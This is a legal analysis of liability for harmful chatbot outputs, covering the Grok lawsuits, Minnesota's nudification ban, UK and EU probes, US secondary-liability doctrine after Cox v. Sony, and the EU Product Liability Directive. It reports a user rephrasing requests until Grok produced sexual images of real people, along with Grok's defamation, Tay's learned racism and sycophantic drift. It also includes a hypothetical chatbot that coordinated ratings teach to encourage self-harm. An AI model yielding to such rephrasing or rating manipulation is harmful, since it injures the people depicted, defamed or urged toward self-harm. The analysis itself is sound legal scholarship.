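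Even if the original picture is xAI's content, a user who downloads and reposts it has provided that copy. X could then claim Section 230 protection for hosting the copy, but the federal Take It Down Act would still require X to remove non-consensual intimate images after a valid request.

### xAI sues one of its users

In July xAI tried to shift the cost of these lawsuits to a user by suing Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output.

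xAI alleges that Harwood opened several accounts under false identities and turned ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. It says Grok refused at first and that he kept changing his requests until it complied. The company wants damages and a permanent ban. It also relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which a user must cover xAI's costs if other people sue over what the user did.

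If the allegations are true, Harwood deserves far more blame than a user who copied a joke without thinking about the person in the photograph, because he would have known from Grok's refusals that he was breaking the rules. But a filter that one persistent amateur can get around by rephrasing may also be evidence that xAI's design was defective, particularly if the company's records showed repeated refusals on linked accounts.

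An indemnity lets xAI try to recover what it pays to the people in the pictures from someone who may not have the money, but it does not reduce what xAI owes them. If Texas law governs the contract, xAI may also struggle to recover losses caused by its own negligence, because Texas courts require a clause covering such losses to be specific and conspicuous.

xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. These are its own figures, from a lawsuit it chose to bring. They suggest that it enforces its rules on a large scale, but they cannot show what share of the abuse it catches. They also sit oddly with Musk's statement in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok.

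### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's ban applies to the companies that supply the technology, so the state doesn't have to settle who created the picture. Lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation. Gizmodo reports that the penalty applies every time someone accesses a deepfake, so a picture seen by 100 people could cost a company $50 million.

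xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates free speech and covers far too much, since the definition of nudity includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. Shirtless men and people in swimwear could count. One of its examples is a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for the company, also thinks the law is too broad. The US Justice Department supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

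On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to halt the law. Both times he pointed to xAI's delay of nearly three months as a sign that the company did not face urgent harm. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state, but he did not decide the constitutional issues, which he called complex. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that xAI planned to appeal and that the state had asked the judge to dismiss the case.

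xAI's objection about breadth is a serious one, because a company facing $500,000 fines may block harmless pictures to be safe. A narrower law could require a realistic image of an identifiable person, made sexual without consent, and exempt obvious satire. Such a law would still cover most of what the plaintiffs describe.

### Investigations in the UK and the EU

The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and has not reached any findings. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

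Under British law, the question of authorship matters less for a platform. The law firm Katten says that AI-generated content shared by users on a social network counts as user-generated content under the Online Safety Act, so the platform has the same duties as if a person had made it. The Act is weaker on developers. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom's case does not include xAI and that the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate images made with standalone chatbots. The UK's privacy regulator is separately investigating how Grok uses personal data.

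The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had not announced a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it in the reports. That reading seems right for a bot that posts its replies on X. Otherwise, a platform could avoid the duty by giving each risky feature a different name.

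The EU has also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The provisional agreement covered systems designed for that purpose and those sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second category fits Grok better, because xAI offers it as a general assistant. A regulator would have to decide which safety measures were reasonable for a model that anyone on X could publicly ask to edit a stranger's photograph. It would not have to prove that xAI wanted the images or that xAI, rather than the user, created them.

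## Inducement and contributory liability after Cox v. Sony (2026)

If a court decides that a user, not xAI, created an unlawful picture, the person in it can still argue that xAI helped or encouraged that user. This is a claim of secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong. US courts developed many of the rules in disputes over copied films and songs, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court made the copyright rules much more favourable to companies. The rules fit AI personas poorly because judges wrote them for companies whose customers misuse a product, while a persona generates its own statements.

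Secondary liability also requires an underlying legal wrong. It isn't illegal for a chatbot to become ruder or more flattering, so nobody can be liable for encouraging the change. The rules matter only when drift leads to something unlawful, such as a libel or a sexual image of a real person made without their consent.

### From the video recorder to file sharing

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners used it to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa (2026) recounts that the justices had first voted five to four against Sony, until Sandra Day O'Connor reconsidered.

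The majority held that selling copying equipment does not make a company liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later. Sony knew that some buyers would copy unlawfully, but it didn't know which ones, and it had no involvement with them after the sale.

Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast relied on the same defence. They gave away software that let people swap files directly between their computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted, a figure the companies disputed. Two lower courts sided with the companies. The appeals court did so because the software also had lawful uses.

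In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and people then infringe. Lawful uses are no defence against evidence of that purpose. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies on several kinds of evidence:

- Both companies courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking where users went "when the lights went off at Napster".
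- Grokster sent out a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted material, and both companies helped users who wrote in with questions about playing copyrighted films.
- Neither company tried to develop a filter, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it believed were monitoring infringement.
- Both companies sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

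The Court gave less weight to the missing filters and the advertising income, which could not have proved an unlawful purpose on their own but strengthened the evidence of promotion. Internal documents counted even if no user ever saw them, because they showed what the companies intended. One StreamCast executive had written that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued". According to a headnote in the Supreme Court Reporter (2009), ordinary technical support and product updates do not create liability in themselves.

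### What the Court decided in Cox

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace pirated songs to particular connections, and MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Cox responded to notices with warnings, then suspensions, and could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

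A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or just under $100,000 per work. An appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the majority opinion for seven justices, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion.

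Thomas held that a service provider is liable as a contributor only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement, which means that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as the file-sharing companies did.
2. The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

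Cox had neither induced infringement nor offered a service tailored to it. It had discouraged piracy, and people use the internet for many other things. Knowing that some subscribers would infringe and doing too little to stop them was not enough to make Cox liable.

This was a large change, because since 1971 appeals courts had held people liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa objects that Thomas gave almost no reasons for dropping that rule and ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony could do nothing about a recorder it had already sold, but Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could stop serving one who kept infringing. This is a good criticism, and it would apply even more strongly to a chatbot, where the company handles every request.

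Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. She would have let copyright owners also use the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which liability depends on whether someone meant to help a wrong succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. For example, if someone gives a gun to a person they are certain will shoot somebody, a court may treat the giver as intending the shooting.

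Cox did not know enough for that inference. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served whole hospitals or military bases. But Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule would protect even a provider that knew far more, such as one that sold a connection to a customer who admitted that a rival provider had cut him off for piracy.

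The two opinions could lead to different results for an AI developer. The developer can often see the account, the request and the output, much more than Cox could see. If one account kept asking for copies of protected novels and the developer knew it would continue, the developer might be liable under Sotomayor's test. Under the majority's rule, it would be liable as a contributor only if it had encouraged the copying or built a service with no significant lawful use.

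*Cox* is a copyright decision, and few of the harms in the incidents since 2016 involved copying. But it matters for user-written characters, because a character based on a television series may copy protected material. After *Cox*, a company that merely knows about such a character and leaves it online is probably not liable for contributing to the user's infringement. The company could still be directly liable if its own model copies protected material in its replies.

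### Aiding and abetting outside copyright

For other wrongs, the closest guidance comes from two unanimous Supreme Court decisions on aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on a Turkish nightclub sued several social media companies, alleging that they knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, recommended its posts through their algorithms, and did too little to remove them. The Court ordered the claims dismissed. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

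Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court rejected a similar claim that Mexico had brought against seven American gun manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rejects all three of Mexico's complaints, which were that the manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels.

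Under Kagan's test, the defendant must do something to further the wrong and must intend to help it succeed. Courts usually look for help with a specific wrongful act. A plaintiff who complains of a whole category of misconduct must show that the defendant's help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act rarely counts unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Routine business that occasionally happens to help a wrongdoer is also unlikely to count.

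The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) describes a supplier that was held responsible for helping a customer break the law. In the 1940s, the Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, or 100 grains. This doctor bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, or at least 30,000 grains a year, 300 times as much. The pharmacy had also offered him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the authorities had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

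The social media companies, by contrast, had treated ISIS like any other user and "at most allegedly stood back and watched". So a company that knows in general terms that some people misuse its product is not an accomplice, even if it could do more to stop them.

These decisions are limited precedents for AI. Both applied federal statutes, and state courts, which decide most injury claims under state law, can develop their own rules. Mexico also had to prove aiding and abetting because a law protects gun makers from most ordinary negligence claims. No equivalent law protects AI developers, so someone harmed by a chatbot may be able to sue its maker for negligence or a design defect without showing that the maker meant to help anyone do wrong.

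### What would count as encouragement?

Liability for a slogan or feature depends mainly on whether it promotes an unlawful use or a lawful one that also attracts wrongdoers. A chatbot that "says what others won't" could just swear more, and an "unfiltered" mode for adult fiction is lawful in most cases. But if a company advertised that its image generator could undress the user's classmates, it would be asking users to break the law, and the generator's lawful uses, such as drawing landscapes, would not be a defense.

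Courts have been reluctant to infer inducement from ambiguous marketing. Sony had urged VCR buyers to record their favourite shows and build a library, and the Court held that neither use was necessarily unlawful. In Mexico's suit against gun makers, Kagan accepted that guns with Spanish names might appeal to cartels, but noted that they might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. By the same reasoning, the word "unfiltered" alone would probably be weak evidence of inducement.

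Grok's promotion falls in between. Musk's bikini picture advertised an editing tool that people were already misusing, but it showed only Musk, who had obviously consented. His request for "divisive facts" invited falsehoods, most of which are lawful. Neither amounts to the open promotion in *Grokster*, though a jury could see the picture differently if internal messages showed that xAI wanted people to make such images of strangers.

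Other evidence would be more damaging. A company might court the customers of an app that had shut down after lawsuits over fake nudes, much as StreamCast pursued Napster's users. Its support staff might explain how to word a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. Its suggested prompts might name real actors. Each of these specific acts would point users towards something unlawful, and a lack of filters would then strengthen the case against the company.

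Knowing about drift and leaving it alone is much less likely to be enough for contributory liability. OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days and withdrew the update. If it had waited a month, the delay would not have made it an accomplice to anything a flattered user did. The delay might have been good evidence for a separate negligence claim, because a careful company acts on a known danger.

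An AI company arguably never merely stands back, since its model keeps writing new answers, but that doesn't prove intent. Cox kept carrying its subscribers' data, and the social media companies' algorithms allegedly kept recommending ISIS posts, yet the Court treated both as ordinary operation. The answer would be different if a company noticed that libellous replies kept people talking and then changed its training to get more of them, which would resemble the pharmacy's discounts.

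Inducement requires the developer to want the unlawful result, and the better the evidence that a company sought a change in its AI's persona, the weaker the case for calling that change drift. A company can still encourage users to exploit drift it didn't plan, for instance by advertising that its model has stopped refusing requests. But for most accidental changes, inducement is the wrong claim to bring against the developer.

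### When the company's system does the speaking

An AI persona composes the words or draws the picture itself, unlike the Betamax, which copied programmes its users chose, or Cox, which provided internet access. The company that runs the persona may therefore be the one that commits the wrong, and its users may be the ones who encourage it.

| What happens | Who may have committed the wrong | Who may have helped or encouraged it |
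|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a fake nude of a real person and posts it | The user, and possibly the company that made the picture | The company, if it promoted such uses |
| A chatbot tells an innocent user a damaging lie about someone | The company | People who planted the lie for the chatbot to find |
| A user dictates a libel and the chatbot repeats it in public | The user, and possibly the company | Anyone who taught the user the trick |
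| A company builds a harmful chatbot on another company's model | The company that runs the chatbot | The supplier of the model |

In the second case, *Cox* gives the company little help, because the decision protects those who supply a service to wrongdoers, not wrongdoers themselves. The user who received Grok's false reply about Cindy Steinberg, for example, committed no wrong to which xAI could have contributed. Anyone suing over such a reply would have to argue that xAI was directly responsible. That would be difficult too, since libel law generally requires some fault on the speaker's part, and it isn't obvious whose state of mind counts when a model generated the words.

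It is also unclear whether a user can induce a machine, because inducement requires another person to encourage and AI systems are not legal persons. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws on the older idea of the innocent agent. If someone tricks a postman into delivering a poisoned parcel, the sender is the poisoner and the postman is blameless. Courts could likewise treat someone who dictated a libel to Tay as the libel's author rather than as someone who encouraged Tay.

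Treating an AI as the user's innocent agent works less well when the user only encourages an answer. The person who asked Grok who could deal with "this problem" did not supply the name or the praise, and treating Grok as that person's agent would ignore xAI's instructions. If the answer had been unlawful, a court could have held both the user and xAI responsible, and the user's encouragement would not by itself have excused the company.

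Inducement works better between users. In *Grokster*, the Court gave instructing people how to infringe as an example of encouragement. Someone who posts a prompt that defeats a filter and urges others to try it on pictures of real women is doing much the same, and could be liable along with anyone who follows the advice. If others simply copy someone's public request, that doesn't prove the person intended to encourage them. The organiser of the 4chan campaign against Tay did intend to encourage others, but racist language is mostly lawful in the United States, so a plaintiff would need to find a libel or some other legal wrong among the results.

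People who rate answers or chat normally are not inducers, because they don't intend a legal wrong. Even an organised group that gave every rude answer a thumbs-up would not be liable for inducement if it wanted only a rude chatbot.

Aiding and abetting fits best when the helper is another company. In May 2025, Judge Conway declined to dismiss Megan Garcia's claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, which would have helped Google argue that it was only selling cloud services on ordinary terms. But Garcia alleged that Google's staff knew the dangers of this particular app. Such knowledge about one customer makes her claim closer to *Direct Sales* than to *Taamneh*, although the pharmacy in *Direct Sales* also pushed its customer to buy more.

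### Does greater control set AI developers apart?

Thomas remarked in *Cox* that internet providers "cannot directly control how their Internet services are used". AI developers have far more control because they choose the training and the system prompt, can filter requests and answers, and often keep the conversations. Drift shows that they do not control every reply, but Microsoft and xAI each switched off a misbehaving chatbot within about a day.

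This difference is real but may not matter much under the rule in *Cox*. Thomas made the remark while describing the facts, and the decision depends on intent. A developer can control its model closely without intending anyone to infringe, so control alone would not make it liable for contributing to a user's infringement.

In April 2025, before *Cox*, a federal judge in New York let the *New York Times* pursue a contributory copyright claim against OpenAI and Microsoft. The judge distinguished the Betamax case because these companies, unlike Sony in that case, had an ongoing relationship with their users. That reasoning is weaker now, because Cox also had an ongoing relationship with its subscribers and won.

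Control matters more for vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. A company can be vicariously liable for copyright infringement, even if it did not know about it, when it had the right and ability to supervise the infringement and received a direct financial benefit from it. Ochoa notes that most courts consider the power to cut off a user sufficient supervision, so nearly every company that hosts a chatbot would meet the first condition.

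The second condition is harder to meet. Cox escaped vicarious liability in the appeals court because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they pirated music. A flat subscription to a general chatbot looks similar. A company would be more exposed if it charged extra for a feature that people bought to copy protected characters. Outside copyright, courts mostly reserve vicarious liability for relationships such as employer and employee, and a chatbot company has no such relationship with its users.

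A developer that publishes its model's weights has much less control. It may never learn who uses the model, and it can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Its position resembles Sony's after selling a video recorder. If courts tied liability closely to control, companies would have a reason to give up control, even where it lets them fix a drifting persona for everyone at once.

### What scholars propose instead

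In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI companies. They think courts should look at how a system works, and they separately discuss systems that only quote existing text, systems that retrieve outside material and systems that learn from human feedback. They want the law to encourage investment in specific safety measures.

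They give an example from their own team. An older version of ChatGPT stated that Mark Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had not been, but he had written about the subject, and they think the model may have connected his name with the offence. No user had supplied the false claim, so a rule that requires a user who did wrong and a company that helped would not cover this case. A court that examined the design could instead ask whether the company should have made the model check such claims or decline to answer.

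This approach suits persona drift because it lets courts treat a bad reward signal differently from a misleading post that a search found. Its drawback is uncertainty, since judges would have to understand systems that change faster than lawsuits proceed. Companies might also choose the design that is easiest to defend in court over the safest one. For example, a system that only quotes other people could be easier to defend but still spread their lies.

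Another proposal would judge companies by the precautions they could reasonably have taken. Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued for this in copyright law in *Unwinding Sony* (2007), borrowing from the test for defective products. A court would ask whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and whether the harm prevented would outweigh the usefulness lost. Menell and Nimmer think Sony would still have won, because the available changes to the Betamax would have hurt lawful users and prevented little harm.

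For AI, the test could also cover how a company runs its system, such as whether it attacks its own model to find weaknesses, filters requests, cuts off repeat offenders and lets outsiders do research. A company would struggle to justify leaving out a filter that stopped 90% of unlawful pictures and wrongly blocked only 0.02% of lawful ones. It would have a much better excuse if the filter blocked 20% of lawful pictures.

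There are serious objections to this too. Outsiders often can't tell what was feasible, because developers keep their methods secret, and what is feasible may change within months. The rule could discourage useful products and even research into safeguards, since a company that invents a good filter may then have to use it. The last objection seems weaker, because other companies and universities also develop safeguards, and a company gains little by waiting for theirs.

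Timing is now a bigger obstacle, because *Cox* leaves lower courts very little room to impose contributory copyright liability for failing to take precautions. Congress could change the rule, but Ochoa doubts it could agree on a law that satisfied the main interest groups. Outside copyright, courts can already consider reasonable precautions in negligence and design-defect claims.

Mukherjee and Chang focus on proof, arguing that an AI system's independence can hide the human choices behind it. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a market report, and it creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for copying, the agents cannot be sued, and the developer can say that it supplied a general-purpose tool. *Cox*, decided three weeks after the paper's date, strengthened the developer's defence.

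The paper proposes "operational agency", which uses features of an AI system as evidence about the people responsible for it. How strongly the system pursues a goal is evidence of their intent, its ability to predict consequences is evidence of their foresight, and its safety measures are evidence of their care. A graph then traces what developers, companies that adapt or deploy the model, and users each contributed. For the Steinberg reply, the graph would connect the model, the troll account, the old instructions and the update that restored them.

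The graph is useful because it requires a court to consider every contributor, but its quality is limited by the company's records. Treating a system's goals as evidence of human intent is riskier. A model may pursue approval because its developer rewarded approval, which is good evidence that the developer chose the reward but poor evidence that the developer wanted the model to encourage a delusion. In a case of drift, a court using this part of the method could wrongly attribute that intention to the developer. None of the paper's five case studies, which range from car crashes to price-fixing, concerns a chatbot's persona.

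### Why liability for knowledge can reward not looking

A rule that makes companies liable only for unlawful outputs they know about and fail to stop gives them a reason to monitor less. Suppose two companies run similar chatbots, each of which would produce 1,000 unlawful outputs a year without intervention. The first company monitors its chatbot, spots 800 of them in time and stops 700. The second doesn't monitor. Under this rule, the first company is liable for 100 outputs and the second for none, even though the first company's chatbot produced 300 unlawful outputs and the second's produced 1,000.

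Courts have a partial remedy called willful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoids the truth as knowing it. In a 2011 patent case that Ochoa describes, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. The doctrine might cover a company that cancels a test because it fears the result, but it would not cover one that never thought of running the test.

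The majority's rule in *Cox* largely removes this problem, because knowledge alone no longer creates contributory liability in copyright. A company can monitor its system without becoming liable just for what it learns, but it can also ignore what it learns. Sotomayor pointed out that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions.

A duty of reasonable care gives better incentives because it covers what a company should have found out. In the example, the second company would have to explain why it did not stop the 700 outputs that ordinary monitoring would have caught. The first would have to explain only the 100 it spotted and let through, and possibly some of the 200 it missed. Trademark law already has a similar rule. The Supreme Court has held that a supplier can be liable if it keeps serving someone it has "reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants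 to use *Cox* to attack that rule.

Taking care can also intrude on users' privacy, because the easiest way for a company to show that it looked for wrongdoing is to read more of their conversations. Many of these users have done nothing wrong and are discussing their health or their marriages.

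## The EU rule on products that keep learning

US claims for contributory liability depend on what a company intended. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects in their products, so from 9 December 2026 someone injured by a chatbot in the European Union may be able to claim compensation without proving intent or carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, and it has rules for products that change after release and for harm that outsiders help to cause. But it covers only a few kinds of harm, and being insulted seldom counts as one of them.

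### Which chatbots the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The wording was "after 9 December" until a correction in May 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. The old directive, from 1985, still governs products released before 9 December, so without the correction neither law would have covered a chatbot released on 9 December.

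The rule covers free chatbots if a company supplies them as part of its business. It covers open-source software only if someone develops or supplies it commercially. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name is a manufacturer even if another company built its model.

Most of today's chatbots came out before the cut-off, and it is unclear when an updated chatbot becomes a new product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is a "substantial modification" under the directive if it increases the danger and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. According to the preamble, continuous learning can cause such a modification, and the product then counts as released when the change happens. An old chatbot that users teach something dangerous could therefore come under the new law. But a company that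 had predicted the change in its risk assessment could argue that the old law still applies.

A chatbot company may also argue that words are not a product. According to a presentation on the German bill by BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, AI systems count as products but the mere content of digital files, such as e-books, does not. Under the old directive, the EU's highest court rejected a reader's claim over a newspaper health tip in 2021. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and the reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

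That case is the company's best precedent, but a chatbot's software generates its advice, while the newspaper would have worked the same way whatever the column said. A claimant can therefore blame the training process that made harmful answers likely. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway made a similar distinction between an app and its expression, and European courts may find it just as hard to apply.

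### A chatbot that users taught to encourage self-harm

Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot called Juno in Germany in January 2027 and retrains it every week on users' ratings. In March, several hundred members of a forum agree to give a thumbs-up whenever Juno speaks approvingly of self-harm. In April, a student named Lena, who has never heard of the forum, tells Juno that she feels worthless. Juno encourages her to hurt herself, and she does. She needs hospital treatment, and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with depression.

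Under Article 10(1), Lena must prove that Juno was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove who taught Juno to behave this way.

Damage is the easiest part of Lena's claim. Article 6 covers personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so both the injury and the depression can count. Lena can claim her medical costs and lost income. Whether she can also claim for pain and suffering depends on national law.

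Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, and several of them help Lena:

- It was reasonably foreseeable that an unhappy person would confide in a companion chatbot.
- Article 7(2)(c) requires the court to consider how any ability to keep learning affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.
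- The court must consider the specific needs of the product's intended users, which matters if the company markets Juno to lonely people.
- If the manufacturer keeps control after release, the court looks at the moment when that control ends instead of the release date.

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer's control includes the ability to supply software updates. The company runs and retrains Juno itself, so it still controlled Juno in April. The court can therefore judge the version that Lena used, even if Juno was safe in January.

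The company could reply that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand every attack. This is a fair argument, since strict liability still requires a defect, but it is weak here because the users only pressed a button the company had given them.

### How Lena could get the company's records

Lena has her chat history and medical records, but the company has the ratings, the training records and the test results. Under Article 9, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown enough to make her claim plausible. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith points out that the company may have to organise the material so that others can understand it, so handing over millions of unexplained log entries might not be enough.

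If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that Juno was defective. Microsoft never released the logs that could show how Tay learned. Under this rule, if a company refused to disclose similar logs in court, the court would have to presume that its product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if Juno broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Lena could argue that encouraging self-harm is an obvious malfunction in a companion chatbot. The company would probably reply that the software was working as designed. Courts have not yet decided how the rule applies to chatbots.

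Once she has established the defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Self-harm is the kind of damage that typically results from a chatbot encouraging it. The company could still try to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that Lena had hurt herself before she opened the app that day.

Article 10(4) applies if proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, perhaps because nobody can trace one answer back through weeks of retraining. Lena then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must presume it, though the company can again rebut the presumption. The claimant must show both the difficulty and the likelihood, so courts will not presume that an AI system is defective just because it is complicated. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording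 for the difficulty requirement, which may conflict with the directive.

### The defences that remain

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's release. This defence would fit Juno, which became dangerous two months after release. But Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, including an update. The weekly retraining changes Juno's model, so it would almost certainly count as an update.

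The result might differ if the company had sold a copy of the model to another business, which then retrained it on its own users' ratings without the company's consent. If the retraining changed the model substantially, the second business would count as the manufacturer of the modified product under Article 8(2). The original company could argue that the defect arose after the sale and outside its control, though Lena might reply that the company could still supply updates.

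The company could also blame the forum, as Microsoft did when it called the abuse of Tay a coordinated attack. But under Article 13(1), the manufacturer owes the full amount even if a third party's act contributed to the damage along with the product's defect. Suppose Lena's losses are €8,000 in medical costs and lost income and €12,000 for pain and suffering, and a judge thinks the forum was 70% to blame. The company still owes her €20,000. It can try to recover some of that from the forum's members under national law, if it can identify them and they can pay.

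Lena's own conduct could matter more. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. That could defeat a claim by a forum member who knew what the group had taught Juno and provoked the answer as a joke. Applying the rule to Lena would be much harsher, because the defective product encouraged the harm she did to herself. But the directive does not define fault, and national courts may treat such cases differently.

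The company's strongest remaining defence is Article 11(1)(e), under which it escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. Product Law Perspective, a law-firm blog, reports that companies can't use this defence for software under their control. That is a mistake, because the exception in Article 11(2) applies only to point (c), the defence that the defect arose later.

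Still, the defence would probably fail here. The test is what the most advanced accessible research could reveal, not what the company's staff knew. By 2025, *LLM Hypnosis* had shown that a few hundred ratings could shift a model's answers, and Williams and colleagues had observed a model learning to harm only vulnerable users. Standard tests in the second study often missed the problem, as the company might point out, but the researchers did find it, so it was discoverable. The defence would work better for a new effect, such as a change in persona that comes from harmless-looking training text and that no available test could reveal.

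The defence also covers knowledge "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". This seems to require a company running a chatbot to keep up with the research, although the wording leaves some doubt about which moment counts. Countries can make exceptions. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

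Article 15 stops the company from limiting its liability to Lena through its terms of service. If the company releases a safer Juno in May, the improvement alone doesn't prove that the April version was defective, but a court can consider a recall or another safety intervention when deciding whether it was.

### Why most insults fall outside

Suppose the forum taught Juno to mock people's looks and religion instead. Lena is humiliated and cancels her subscription, but she doesn't become ill. She has no claim under the directive because she has suffered none of the damage listed in Article 6, even though Juno's persona has drifted just as far and the company had just as much control over it.

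| What the drifted chatbot does | Is the harm covered? |
|---|---|
| Insults a user, who feels humiliated | No |
| Insults a user for months, causing a diagnosed illness | Possibly, if the user can establish a defect and causation |
| Tells an employer a lie that costs someone a job | No, unless it also causes a medically recognised illness |
| Persuades a user to make a bad investment | No |
| Deletes a user's family photographs | Yes, because they are not professional data |
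| Makes a sexual image of a stranger, who develops a diagnosed illness | Possibly, because the injured person need not be a user |

A claim for emotional distress has to follow from damage on the list. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf, stating that a company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

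The directive would therefore have done little about Tay's racism or Grok's praise of Hitler, even if it had applied at the time. It fits the deaths and injuries alleged against Character.AI far better. This limit is defensible, since strict liability for every offensive sentence would give companies a strong reason to make chatbots refuse any sensitive subject. However, it leaves out most of the best-known cases of shared drift.

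The directive leaves national laws on insult, privacy and discrimination in place, so people can still use them. Many claims under those laws require proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 parliamentary debate in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules and Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. That reply is weak for someone like Lena, because the Act mainly regulates companies and does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

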